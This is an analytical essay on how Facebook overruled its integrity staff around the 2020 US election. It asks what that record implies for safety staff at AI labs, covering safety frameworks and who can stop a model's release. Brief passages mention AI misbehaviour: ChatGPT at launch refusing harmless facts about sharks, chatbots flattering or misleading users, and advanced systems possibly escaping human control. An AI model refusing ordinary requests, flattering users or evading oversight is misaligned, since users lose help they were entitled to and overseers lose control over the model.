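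A data scientist wrote to Rosen in early September with a more drastic request, to pause all group recommendations until after the election. Facebook instead stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old and, in October, any American group that its software classed as civic. In the figures behind the decision, groups that Facebook later took down for breaking its rules accounted for 14.6 per cent of users' views of civic groups in "Groups You Should Join", compared with 0.8 per cent for other groups. Facebook made both changes permanent in 2021, about five years after Monica Lee had identified the same feature as a route into extremist groups.

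Civic Integrity also prepared 63 "break the glass" measures for emergencies, which came to include these limits on recommendations. One of the strongest was proportional demotion. If the software rated a post 10 per cent likely to be hate speech, Facebook reduced its distribution by 10 per cent. Automatic removal required the software to be right 95 per cent of the time, and at that standard it caught only about 1 per cent of hate speech. An employee estimated that to catch even 10 per cent, Facebook would have to act on posts where the software was right less than a quarter of the time, so more than three-quarters of those posts would be innocent. Showing innocent posts to somewhat fewer people is easier to defend than deleting them. Zuckerberg at first limited the strength of this demotion because he was worried about MSI, and later allowed it at full strength only in emergencies.

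The memo gives dates for a dozen of the measures, including these:

| Measure | Start | Withdrawal | Return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional demotion of likely incitement | 26 October 2020 | 3 December | After 6 January 2021 | Ended 25 January |
| "Virality circuit breaker" for links to unfamiliar sites | 9 October | 10 December | None listed | Ended |
| Demoting people who repeatedly posted debunked claims | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January | Ended 29 January |
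| Demoting posts with voter-fraud keywords | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January, for new false claims | Ended 30 January |
| Favouring higher-quality news publishers | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | Ended 16 February |
| Demoting probable hate speech by half | 5 November | Weakened 9 December | 6 January | Permanent from 25 January |
| No recommendations of civic groups | 20 October | None | Not needed | Permanent |

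Facebook withdrew at least 34 of the 63 measures after its target date of 8 December, according to the memo. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021), an Associated Press article, cites a figure of up to 22 from an internal spreadsheet. Haugen said that Facebook had switched off the measures "to prioritize growth over safety".

In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen (2021) replied that the company had responded to specific signals, such as spikes in reported posts, and had turned some measures off gradually as those signals returned to normal. He wrote that many of the measures stayed on until the inauguration, and that blaming the riot on how Facebook handled them was "absurd". In a statement quoted by Riley, the company compared the measures to closing all of a town's roads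 to deal with a temporary threat.

The documents support part of Rosen's account. By early December Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had fallen back to their pre-election levels, and on 7 December its security team thought the protests were losing momentum. But the withdrawal was less careful than he suggested. On 8 December an employee noted that Facebook had mistakenly switched off three measures too early, including a freeze on comments in groups with a lot of hate speech, and the company decided to leave them off. It also refused Senator Blumenthal's request to keep its protections until Georgia's runoff election in January, on the grounds that they were for national events. Even John Hegeman, the head of News Feed, failed to get the virality circuit breaker made permanent.

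Growth mattered most in decisions about a cap on group invitations. In mid-October Facebook limited each user to 100 invitations a day, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250. The cap targeted people who recruited in bulk. In the "Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed that Joe Biden had stolen the election, 0.3 per cent of members sent 30 per cent of the invitations. Facebook dropped the cap on 16 December because of its effect on group growth, restored it after the riot, and dropped it again after its Growth team "urgently" asked for an end to such limits.

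An assessment from February 2021 found that the cap had reduced accepted invitations by 16 to 29 per cent and the number of people joining groups by 3 to 5 per cent, with no statistically significant effect on "the downstream metrics that we care most about". It does not specify those metrics. The Growth team had a good case if the metrics measured harm, but if they measured how much people used Facebook, the cap reduced usage less than the team claimed. The assessment also found that the cap had restrained hundreds of people who were inviting others to the first Stop the Steal group. Yet that group gained more than 361,000 members in under a day with the cap in force, so keeping the cap through December probably would not have stopped the movement.

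The changes that lasted had little effect on engagement or were narrow. Removing the angry face's points had no measured effect on activity, and people could still search for a political group that Facebook no longer recommended. The partial cut to downstream MSI covered only civic and health posts. Facebook accepted broader changes to the feed mainly while it feared violence. Concerns other than engagement also held up broader changes. Zuckerberg delayed the measure favouring higher-quality publishers in October because he did not want to alter people's news sources just before they voted, which is a respectable reason unrelated to MSI.

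### Facebook's defence

In September 2021, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, set out the company's general defence in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He called it "just plain false" that Facebook did research and then systematically ignored whatever was inconvenient. He wrote that researchers propose many changes, and that some would do more damage to other important things than the problem they are meant to solve. He argued that a company can reject those changes and still take research seriously. He also accused the Journal of picking quotations that made hard questions look as if they had one right answer.

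In an October 2021 post, Zuckerberg also argued that Facebook has no commercial interest in promoting angry or harmful posts, because advertisers do not want their ads beside them. He gave the 2018 ranking change as an example of putting people's wellbeing first. *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users* (Ortutay, 2021) quotes a statement in which Facebook reported $13 billion in spending on safety and security and more than 40,000 people working on it.

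Clegg is right that a list of rejected ideas proves little by itself, because any team that proposes changes to a product used by billions of people will have some bad ideas. But his argument depends on what the "other important considerations" were. In April 2020 the consideration Stepanov recorded was the meaningful social interactions metric (MSI), and neither Clegg nor Zuckerberg explained why a fall in MSI would have been worse for users than the misinformation. Zuckerberg's example is also weaker than it looks, because a decline in comments was one reason for the 2018 change.

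The charge that Facebook put profit before safety also has problems. In Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation*, the committee's investigators wrote that they had expected to find platforms resisting action in 2020 to protect their profits, but found little direct evidence of this. People who argued for bold measures were more likely to meet political objections than explicitly financial ones, and the investigators described a pattern at Facebook of trying not to anger the political right. Financial motives may have gone unstated, since an employee who defends MSI or group growth may never mention money. Still, the finding is more credible because it comes from critics of the company, and it fits the vetoes that Kaplan's policy staff reportedly imposed.

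### Why a leak cannot give the rate of refusal

Facebook also complained that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions about it. This is correct for conclusions about how often the company overruled its staff. As an invented example, suppose integrity staff make 200 proposals and executives overrule 40 of them. An employee who thinks the company is behaving badly copies the documents on 30 of those 40, but on only 15 of the other 160.

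| | All proposals | Proposals in the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled | 40 | 30 |
| Not overruled | 160 | 15 |
| Total | 200 | 45 |
| **Share overruled** | **20%** | **67%** |

A journalist who accurately counted the genuine documents in this leak would still get a figure more than three times too high, because the employee was eight times as likely to copy the papers on an overruled proposal as those on other proposals (75 per cent against about 9 per cent). If she had been only twice as likely, a leak showing 67 per cent overruled would mean a true rate of 50 per cent. Nobody has a good estimate of this ratio for Haugen's documents, so the share of refusals among them cannot be converted into a rate for Facebook.

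Much of what integrity staff achieved was too routine to interest a whistleblower. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, a survey written from Meta's perspective, describes some of this work. Software matches new posts to claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, and models trained on hate speech in some languages help to find it in others. Facebook also demotes some suspect posts while they wait for review. Someone had to propose each of these systems and get it approved, but staff had little reason to write memos complaining about them afterwards.

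The record also omits some refusals. After the election, Chakrabarti suggested a working group to study the flood of posts attacking the result. By his account, Rosen said no because even studying the problem would "create momentum and expectation for action". The refusal is known because Chakrabarti described it in a complaint to human resources after Facebook had broken up his team. He had reason to be bitter, but Brian Fishman, who ran policy on dangerous organisations, also recalled no follow-up to the suggestion before 6 January. A refusal like this can also prevent later ones, because the question is treated as settled. When staff raised stronger demotions again in September 2020, Hegeman was sympathetic but said they would be "relitigating a prior decision", which Zuckerberg had made that April.

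The emergency measures offer a partial check on the leaked record, because the committee obtained the full list of 63 with their dates. Jackson (2024), who helped to write the leaked memo, says in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the memo describes only twelve of them. Facebook had switched off eight of those twelve (67 per cent) before the riot, compared with at least 34 of the full 63 (54 per cent). The gap is modest and may be smaller, since 34 is a minimum. But Facebook had agreed to use all of these measures at least once, so even the full list does not show how many proposals it turned down.

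Haugen's selection of documents is much less of a problem for evidence about particular decisions. Stepanov's memo records what Zuckerberg told her, whatever else Haugen copied. A reader can still be misled if earlier or later documents are missing, so Facebook's replies and later policy changes matter in each case.

### Experiments on reshares and chronological feeds

Even a complete record of refusals would not show whether the staff had been right. For the 2020 election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on users who had agreed to take part. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reported that Andrew Guess of Princeton University was lead author of two of the resulting papers, published in *Science* in July 2023. Each experiment ran from late September to late December 2020 and included more than 23,000 Facebook users. The second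 also covered Instagram.

In one experiment the researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a randomly chosen group. This went much further than the 2019 proposal, which would only have ranked distant reshares lower. People in the group saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. The researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes or in polarisation.

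The other experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which Haugen had recommended to senators as a remedy. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Their attitudes again did not change measurably. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, added in its introduction that a companion study had reduced posts from like-minded sources and also found no effect on attitudes.

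These results support both sides of the argument inside Facebook about reshares. Staff were right that reshares carried a lot of untrustworthy material, and executives were right that removing them would reduce engagement. Removing them also reduced users' news knowledge, a drawback the staff's case had not included. On chronological feeds, the results count against Haugen's argument, at least on misinformation.

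The findings on attitudes are less damaging to the staff's case than they first appear. Staff complained that the 2018 score changed what publishers and parties posted. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people cannot test this, because a party has no reason to change its posts when almost all of its followers still have the old feed. Three months is also a short time to change anyone's politics, especially during a presidential election.

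In September 2024 the journal published *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, in which Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticised the paper on chronological feeds for not taking account of the emergency measures. The comparison group had the usual ranked feed, but Facebook had altered its ranking to suppress false claims about voter fraud, and a change in ranking would have little effect on a feed sorted by time. If the change made the ranked feed contain less misinformation than usual, the chronological feed would look worse, and readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. The dates fit this concern, since Facebook favoured higher-quality publishers from 7 November to 10 December, in the middle of the experiment.

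According to Jackson, the study's authors stood by their methods and results and said they had always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta made them sound. Both sides can be largely right. The experiment accurately compared two feeds that existed in late 2020, but one of them was an emergency version, so the result on misinformation may not hold for an ordinary month. The criticism applies less to the finding on attitudes, although that also comes from an unusual period. If the critics are right about the size of the effect, the case for the emergency measures that Civic Integrity had designed is stronger.

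Other researchers doubt that feed ranking is the main problem. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the behavioural research and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, while a narrow fringe with strong motives seeks it out. Facebook's staff had noticed something similar. According to the committee's memo, misinformation confined to particular communities could be two or three times as common as the viral kind, and harder to detect. Slowing viral posts would do little about it. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, cautioned in Science that recommendations of friends, pages and groups may divide people even if feed ranking does not. Facebook's permanent limits on group recommendations were aimed at that risk.

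More recent evidence gives more support to the idea that ranking affects attitudes. In November 2025 Science published an experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X, without needing the company's cooperation. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, called it some of the clearest causal evidence so far that algorithms shape political polarisation. The researchers changed the ranking of posts that expressed hostility between parties, according to the experiment's title as cited in Tucker and Allen (2025), *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*. X is a different platform with different users, but singling out hostile posts resembles what Facebook's integrity staff proposed for posts that people called "bad for the world" more closely than removing every reshare or sorting the whole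 feed by time does.

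## Three views of what Facebook's record implies for AI safety staff

Facebook's integrity staff could identify a harm correctly, and even show that a remedy worked, without getting the company to adopt it. Some people who compare AI labs to Facebook expect the labs' safety staff to lose influence in the same way, while others think the labs differ in ways that give these staff a better chance of keeping it. Many people who did integrity work at social media companies are more interested in the methods they used, which they want the labs to adopt whether or not safety staff win internal arguments.

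### The argument that the pattern will repeat

Casey Newton described a cycle in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), published in his technology newsletter, Platformer. Eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind had just published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Newton had seen something similar at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires "idealistic workers" to build safeguards against the harms its platform might cause, and at first prioritises their work. Then executives lose enthusiasm, "commercial incentives take over", and the team gradually loses its funding. Some members talk to a reporter or sign an open letter. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says its work is now everyone's responsibility.

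Newton's examples from Meta and Google are Haugen and Timnit Gebru, a researcher whom Google fired from its AI ethics team. He traces the change at OpenAI to November 2022, when the nonprofit research lab released ChatGPT and soon came to resemble an ordinary Silicon Valley start-up. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most employees threatened to quit unless he came back, and he did. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. The company told the New York Times that it was proud of its safety record.

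Facebook's history fits most of this, including the announcement at the end, since the company said that dissolving Civic Integrity would spread its members' experience more widely. But the order was different, because Haugen dates her first contact with a reporter to the day Facebook dissolved the team. The reorganisation was therefore one of her reasons for speaking out and could not have been a punishment for it. OpenAI had also disbanded its superalignment team before the open letter, though the team's leaders had already resigned. Facebook's case is discouraging for a researcher who hopes to protect her team by keeping her complaints inside the company.

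Newton chose companies where the cycle had already finished, so his examples cannot show how often it happens. His account is also consistent with a team doing a good deal of useful work in its early years. Civic Integrity prepared the 63 emergency measures for the 2020 election only months before Facebook broke up the team. Someone who accepts all of Newton's account might still take a job at a lab, as long as she joins early and is prepared to leave.

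Zoë Hitzig explains why a company might behave like this even if nobody in charge intends it. She spent two years at OpenAI, where she helped shape how it built and priced its models and worked on early safety policies. She resigned in February 2026, the week OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, and published a New York Times essay called "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she doesn't consider ads immoral, and that the first ones would probably follow OpenAI's rules that ads must be labelled and must not influence answers. She worried about later versions because, she wrote, OpenAI was building an "economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

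Hitzig's evidence from Facebook concerns privacy. In its early years the company promised that users would control their data and vote on changes to its policies. It later ended the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes the company had presented as giving people more control had made private information public. She says this happened gradually, under pressure from an advertising business that rewarded engagement. Because she relies on broken promises to users, her argument would hold even if Haugen's documents greatly exaggerated how often Facebook overruled its integrity staff.

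Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* predicted that AI companies would face pressure to put ads in conversations, where users would find it hard to tell a good recommendation from a paid one. But Hitzig points out that Anthropic says it will never run ads on its chatbot, Claude, and that its revenue strategy is "completely different", so her argument is much stronger against some labs than others. Not all of Anthropic's safety staff are content, though. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* reported public departures from both companies in the same week.

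Other critics look at how much the labs spend on safety. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in these jobs looked like "a rounding error" compared with the money spent on making models more powerful. Her estimate is rough, as she says. Headcount is also a poor guide to influence, as Facebook's large safety workforce shows.

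Put together, Newton's and Hitzig's arguments run as follows:

1. A company starts safety work when it costs little, and later comes to depend on revenue that some of this work would reduce or delay.
2. The executives who answer for that revenue also decide on the safety team's proposals and budget, and on whether the team continues to exist.
3. Executives in this position usually protect the revenue, and they weaken the company's own rules when the rules get in the way.
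4. AI labs have come to depend on such revenue, and their executives have the same control.
5. So safety staff will lose influence as the labs grow.

Facebook's record supports the first three premises fairly well, at least for Facebook. It cannot support the fourth, which is about different companies with different products, so the argument depends mostly on whether that premise holds. Hitzig argues for it in detail, but only for OpenAI and mainly for advertising. Newton's version requires only some kind of commercial pressure, such as a rush to release a model before a competitor does, so it applies to more labs. However, he says less about how this pressure would affect a particular decision.

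Hitzig does not think the outcome is inevitable, and her remedies target particular premises. She proposes a surcharge on businesses that use AI for work they once paid people to do. The money would subsidise free or cheap access for everyone else and reduce the need for ads. American telecom carriers already pay into a similar fund for rural and low-income customers. She also proposes a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding authority over how the company uses people's conversations, including for targeted ads. Her third suggestion is to put users' data in a trust or cooperative legally bound to act in their interests. The board and the trust would take some decisions away from the executives who answer for revenue. But all three proposals are about access and data, and none would give safety staff a say over whether a dangerous model goes on sale.

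### The argument that AI labs are different

Few defenders of the labs discuss Facebook's integrity staff, but Altman answered the broader comparison with social media at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had likened Facebook to cigarette makers, said that Congress had failed to act on social media in time. Altman replied that it was "tempting to use the frame of social media", but "this is not social media" (Axios, 2023). He also called ChatGPT "a single-player experience" (Rappler, 2023). When another senator warned him about companies whose revenue depends on screen time, he said that OpenAI did not design its systems to maximise engagement and had no advertising-based model. He said this gave it a "different shape than ad supported social media", according to the rush transcript in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

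The single-player point is sound but limited. Facebook's staff spent much of their time on how ranking spread a post from one user to the next, and a private conversation with a chatbot has no chain of reshares. But a chatbot can still flatter or mislead each user individually. The point about advertising stayed true for less than three years. Altman had not ruled out ads. He told the same hearing "I wouldn't say never" when a senator asked about them, and in 2024 he was still calling them a last resort, according to Olson's column *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (2026). He also told the senators that OpenAI was so short of GPUs, the chips that run its models, that it would prefer people to use its products less. That was a real difference from Facebook, but it would last only until OpenAI had enough chips.

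The rest of the case has to come from more general arguments about the labs, the most familiar of which is their founding purpose. Altman told the senators that a nonprofit governed OpenAI and that its charter committed it to maximising the safety of AI systems. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) says that the company was founded on a belief in "safe and beneficial AI". A stated mission doesn't bind anyone by itself, but it affects who applies for jobs, and skilled researchers are scarce enough for this to matter. Fortune (2024) reported pay packages as high as $10 million, and took Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic as a sign that a lab's commitment to safety could help it recruit. A lab that cannot easily replace the people who object has a reason to listen to them.

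Facebook's managers seem to have had less to fear from resignations. Carlos Gomez Uribe and George Volichenko both left after the company weakened or refused their proposals, and neither departure is known to have changed a decision. OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how much power they had together, but used it to bring back a chief executive. Newton thought one reason was that their shares would be worth millions if the company did well. So researchers at a lab may have more bargaining power than Facebook's integrity staff did, but most of them may not want to use it for the safety team.

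A second difference is that the labs have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model's capabilities require before training or release continues. Anthropic created one in the summer of 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about a year. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them (*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 2023). Facebook's integrity staff had nothing similar to appeal to. Zuckerberg's condition for the broader downstream MSI change protected engagement from safety changes, whereas a safety framework is meant to state in advance how dangerous a model can be before the company must add safeguards or stop.

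Safety research can also make an AI product better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they preferred. 80,000 Hours says this has helped developers control their models and has arguably sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people ask is more useful. Facebook's executives rarely had such an easy choice, since changes that made posts less provocative usually reduced comments. They did accept some changes that required no sacrifice, such as the last cut to the angry emoji's weight. A lab that funds only the safety research that improves its product would be acting much the same way. Delays and restrictions are harder to accept because they don't attract customers.

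The leaders of AI labs also talk about the dangers more openly than Facebook's did. Nick Clegg and Mark Zuckerberg spent 2021 disputing what the company's own research showed about harm, whereas Altman told senators that AI "creates serious risks" and that he was nervous about its power to manipulate voters. An executive who has said this in public will find it awkward to tell a safety researcher that her worry is far-fetched, but he may still go ahead with the plan that worries her. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* notes that Altman had earlier described the kind of scenario Hitzig fears as a dystopia. OpenAI put ads in ChatGPT anyway. It says its rules will prevent that scenario, which may turn out to be true.

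The last difference is legal. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, and Carozza and Nossel (2025) write in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that legal experts largely agree the law will not protect AI companies in the same way. They expect irresponsible policies could bring "paralyzing legal claims". The family of a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot has already sued the company Character.AI, which is citing the First Amendment in its defense. A safety researcher who predicts this kind of harm is therefore warning her employer about legal costs it may face, which was usually not true of a Facebook data scientist who predicted angrier politics.

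The legal contrast is smaller than it was because several states took Meta to trial in 2026 over the design of its products. Liability can also backfire, because a company that expects lawsuits may discourage staff from putting warnings in writing. Still, a company facing serious claims for damages probably could not treat safety as entirely optional.

As a chain of premises, the case looks like this:

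1. Facebook's executives overruled integrity staff largely because effective changes reduced engagement, and rejecting them had few immediate costs.
2. Some safety work at an AI lab makes the model more useful, so the lab gains from accepting it.
3. When safety and revenue do conflict, the lab's mission, its published conditions, its need for scarce researchers and its legal exposure give executives reasons to accept a loss.
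4. Those reasons remain strong as revenue and competition grow.
5. So Facebook's record is a poor guide to how labs will treat their safety staff.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Even Newton could accept that a young lab listens to its safety staff, since his cycle begins that way. A lab can rewrite its safety framework, change how it earns money and, with more difficulty, change how it is governed, but it cannot repeal liability law. The legal difference should therefore last longer than the others, provided that legislators and courts don't extend protection to AI companies.

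The careers advice has become more guarded. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* (2023) said, with some uncertainty, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "seem reasonably inclined towards safety". The August 2024 update mentions the resignations from OpenAI that spring and the financial pressure OpenAI had put on departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. It still recommends some jobs at the labs, mainly because staff there have better models, more computing power and stronger colleagues for safety research. But it says wanting to influence a lab's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take one. Because the case for these jobs depends little on inside influence, most of it would stand even if Newton were right.

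### The argument that the methods carry over

Former platform staff also distinguish useful work from influence. The Integrity Institute's *Building Integrity into AI Systems* argues that many of the challenges of making AI "safe" are ones integrity workers have faced for years. In April 2023, a group of the institute's members (Mehta, Amos and colleagues, 2023) described themselves in *Why AI May Make Integrity Jobs Harder* as professionals in "what can go wrong" who could act as a layer between AI developers and society. They objected to "post-hoc safety", in which a company releases a product and lets its users test it. They suggested preparing for AI releases as platforms prepare for elections, by predicting how people will react before, during and after the event.

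Their methods, such as demoting deep reshares, go beyond deciding which posts to remove. Sahar Massachi, a co-founder of the institute, prefers the word "integrity" because it suggests a structure that people are abusing, and so directs attention to behaviour and product design as well as content (Berkman Klein Center, 2022). An AI lab might similarly limit how many requests a new account can make in an hour, which would slow a fraudster whose individual requests all look innocent.

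Dave Willner gives the most technical version of the argument. He helped write Facebook's first content policies and was later head of trust and safety at OpenAI. After leaving, he worked at Stanford with Samidh Chakrabarti, the former head of Civic Integrity, on using language models to moderate content. Willner thinks Facebook failed mainly because platforms are bad at sorting content into categories. In his talk *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (2024), he said that people instead blame the company's bad values, as if Zuckerberg could prevent every harm if he wanted to. When twelve full-time Facebook employees who had worked on child sexual abuse material for a year were asked to classify it separately, they agreed only about 40 per cent of the time. When Facebook first sent nudity moderation to contractors in India, they removed photos of people kissing and holding hands because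 they understood the written rule about sexually explicit material differently.

AI labs face the same problem, he argued, because they train models on examples of good behaviour that people must first sort, and crude sorting produces a crude model. At launch, ChatGPT would not give users facts about sharks because its training against violence had gone too far. But language models may help solve the problem. Willner said that within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4, his group had it applying a written policy, and its decisions matched his more than 90 per cent of the time. That figure measures consistency with one expert, who may himself be wrong, but consistency still matters because Facebook's reviewers lacked it.

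If Willner is right about Facebook, part of its record is weak evidence about whether executives listen. Facebook's trouble with removing hate speech automatically supports his view, since caring more would not have made the software more accurate. But his view cannot explain the best-documented refusals, because neither demoting deep reshares nor removing downstream MSI for all posts required software that could classify posts well.

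Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on digital safety at TikTok, is more concerned with how companies organise the work. Her *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) draws five lessons from the platforms. Safety teams should include specialists in subjects such as child development, and companies should plan for safety from the start, since adding it after launch costs more and works less well. They should also disclose failures before someone leaks them, prepare to detect harms that nobody predicted, and involve the people most likely to be harmed. As an example of early planning, she says a product's specification could state when the system must stop and ask the user for approval, as well as what it must do and how fast.

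Vykhrest thinks AI developers and platform staff have been working on similar problems without talking to each other enough. She thinks AI is spreading so fast that the labs must avoid the platforms' mistakes, such as taking years to set up a shared database to identify terrorist content. But she doesn't claim that the old methods cover everything. Social media mostly amplified what users posted, while advanced AI systems "actively generate, decide and act", and could help with weapons or escape human control. Counting user reports is a sensible way to find a new kind of scam, but it would be a poor way to discover that a model can help someone make a weapon.

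Carozza and Nossel, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, want the labs to adopt some of the platforms' procedures. They say users should be able to challenge answers they think are false or harmful, and to reach a human in severe cases. They also want companies to bring in extra human experts during wars and disasters. They contrast Meta's community standards, which run to roughly 80 pages, with its AI use policy of about three pages and OpenAI's guidelines of about a thousand words. They credit Meta with being the only social media company to accept meaningful outside oversight. They are hardly neutral, since their board provides that oversight, but they acknowledge that platforms prefer as few restraints as they can get away with.

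The other advocates also have a personal stake, since they are describing their own skills as valuable to a rich new industry. Some are modest about what those skills achieved. A former platform worker wrote in *Why Haidt and Schmidt’s Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient* that he and his colleagues had not fixed the problem, but that others could learn from "the small but measurable progress we made".

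Their shared argument needs these premises:

1. AI products cause some of the same harms as social media, and their makers also have to apply rules to an enormous number of cases.
2. Platform staff learned through experience which methods reduce those harms.
3. These methods still work when a model produces the content or takes the action itself.
4. A lab can get much of the benefit without giving safety staff power over releases.
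5. So people who bring these methods to a lab can reduce harm even if its executives often overrule them.

The claim that the methods will help "whatever happens to influence" depends on the fourth premise, which is true of only some methods. A more accurate filter reduces harm as soon as someone installs it. But Vykhrest wants experts "integrated into decision-making, not just consulted", and planning for safety from the start is of little use if nobody will change the plan. Carozza and Nossel say it took scandals to force platforms to take safety more seriously, which suggests that knowing the right methods was not enough. The former platform staff have a strong case when it comes to rules, filters and user reports, but like everyone else, they need access to power for anything that would delay or restrict a profitable product.

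### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement would disappear if people could agree on the answers to four questions:

1. **Who can stop a release?** Newton's cycle assumes that executives under commercial pressure have the last word. The case for the labs assumes that boards, published conditions or outside authorities can hold them to a decision they would rather not make.
2. **What does a lab weigh a safety objection against?** At Facebook it was often a measured loss of engagement. Hitzig expects advertising to create the same conflict at OpenAI, while defenders of the labs think safety and commercial success conflict less often.
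3. **Can staff show harm before release?** Facebook's staff could rely on live tests. The platform methods will carry over more fully if labs can produce evidence of that quality for the harms they fear most, some of which nobody could ethically test on the public.
4. **What can staff disclose, and what has disclosure achieved?** Haugen could copy documents that recorded specific decisions. If safety staff at a lab can do something similar, and if regulators or customers act on it, then losing an argument inside the company need not be the end of the matter.

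## Who can stop a release

Nobody at Facebook could block a product change that Mark Zuckerberg wanted. *The case against Mark Zuckerberg*, a 2021 Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer based on Haugen's documents and interviews with former staff, reports that he was chief executive and chairman and controlled 58 per cent of the voting shares. Shareholders elect the board, so if every other investor had voted to replace his directors, he would still have won 58 to 42. Marc Goldstein, of a firm that advises investors on how to vote, called this "unprecedented at a company of this scale".

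No single person owns a comparable share of the votes at OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies have bodies meant to restrain the chief executive. Whether this helps safety staff depends on what those bodies can do about a particular release and whether they would dare to do it.

### The steps below Zuckerberg

Most integrity proposals never reached Zuckerberg. A team first had to explain how its change might affect growth and engagement. In 2019 Civic Integrity heard that he was worried about "false positives", legitimate posts taken down by mistake, and soon had to estimate how many each project would produce. That was a reasonable requirement for a team whose software hides people's posts, but one person who quit complained that "we had to justify our existence when other teams didn't". If growth teams didn't have to estimate how much harm their launches would spread, the procedure favoured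 growth teams before any executive had looked at a proposal.

Samidh Chakrabarti, who led Civic Integrity, took some requests to Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, who could refuse them himself. The public policy staff, who dealt with politicians and governments, could also step in. In December 2020, an employee wrote that the policy staff "commonly veto launches which have significant negative impacts on politically sensitive actors", Bloomberg News reported. The employee proposed a firewall between the people with political jobs and the people who design the platform, like the one between a newspaper's business side and its editors.

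Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the team that sets the company's community standards also takes advice from engineering, human rights, safety and other departments. This doesn't answer the complaint, which was about changes to the ranking algorithms. Many departments can also give advice while only one department's objections stop a launch.

AI labs have policy departments too. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit the company that April, on the "increasing amount of influence by the communications and lobbying wings of OpenAI". He was referring to influence over what safety researchers could publish, and there is no public evidence that those departments have vetoed a safeguard.

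Few proposals reached Zuckerberg, and staff had already changed those to suit him. They spent months revising the nine suggestions he considered in April 2020. For each one, data scientists added a row on how it would affect free speech, Facebook's public image and MSI, because they knew he cared about these. Anna Stepanov recorded that month that he would not accept a material loss of MSI. A former employee said his response deflated the people involved.

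Zuckerberg also made decisions outside the News Feed. In late 2020 Vietnam's government threatened to take Facebook offline unless it censored dissidents. Three people familiar with the decision said that Zuckerberg personally chose to comply. One of them said he argued that going offline would do even more harm to free speech in Vietnam. That is a serious argument, though Facebook also stood to lose a market that Amnesty International had valued at over $1 billion a year. Facebook blocked more than 2,200 posts by Vietnamese users in the second half of 2020, up from 834 in the first half.

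The case of Alex Jones, an American conspiracy theorist, is more relevant to AI labs because it involved a written rule. In 2019 Facebook's strategic response team recommended banning Jones and removing posts that praised him, according to Business Insider. The company's policy on dangerous individuals required both. Zuckerberg banned Jones but let other users keep praising him. A former member of the policy staff told BuzzFeed News that Zuckerberg "changed the rules" because he disliked the penalty they required. The safety frameworks at AI labs are also written rules, and they can't restrain an executive who is able to change them in the same way.

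### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that crosses the "High" threshold in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that crosses the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

Suppose a new model turns out to be unusually good at breaking into computers. The decision would go through these steps:

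1. Safety staff test the model and report on what it can do and on how well the proposed safeguards work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews both reports. It judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release the model, as OpenAI explained when it published the framework.
3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
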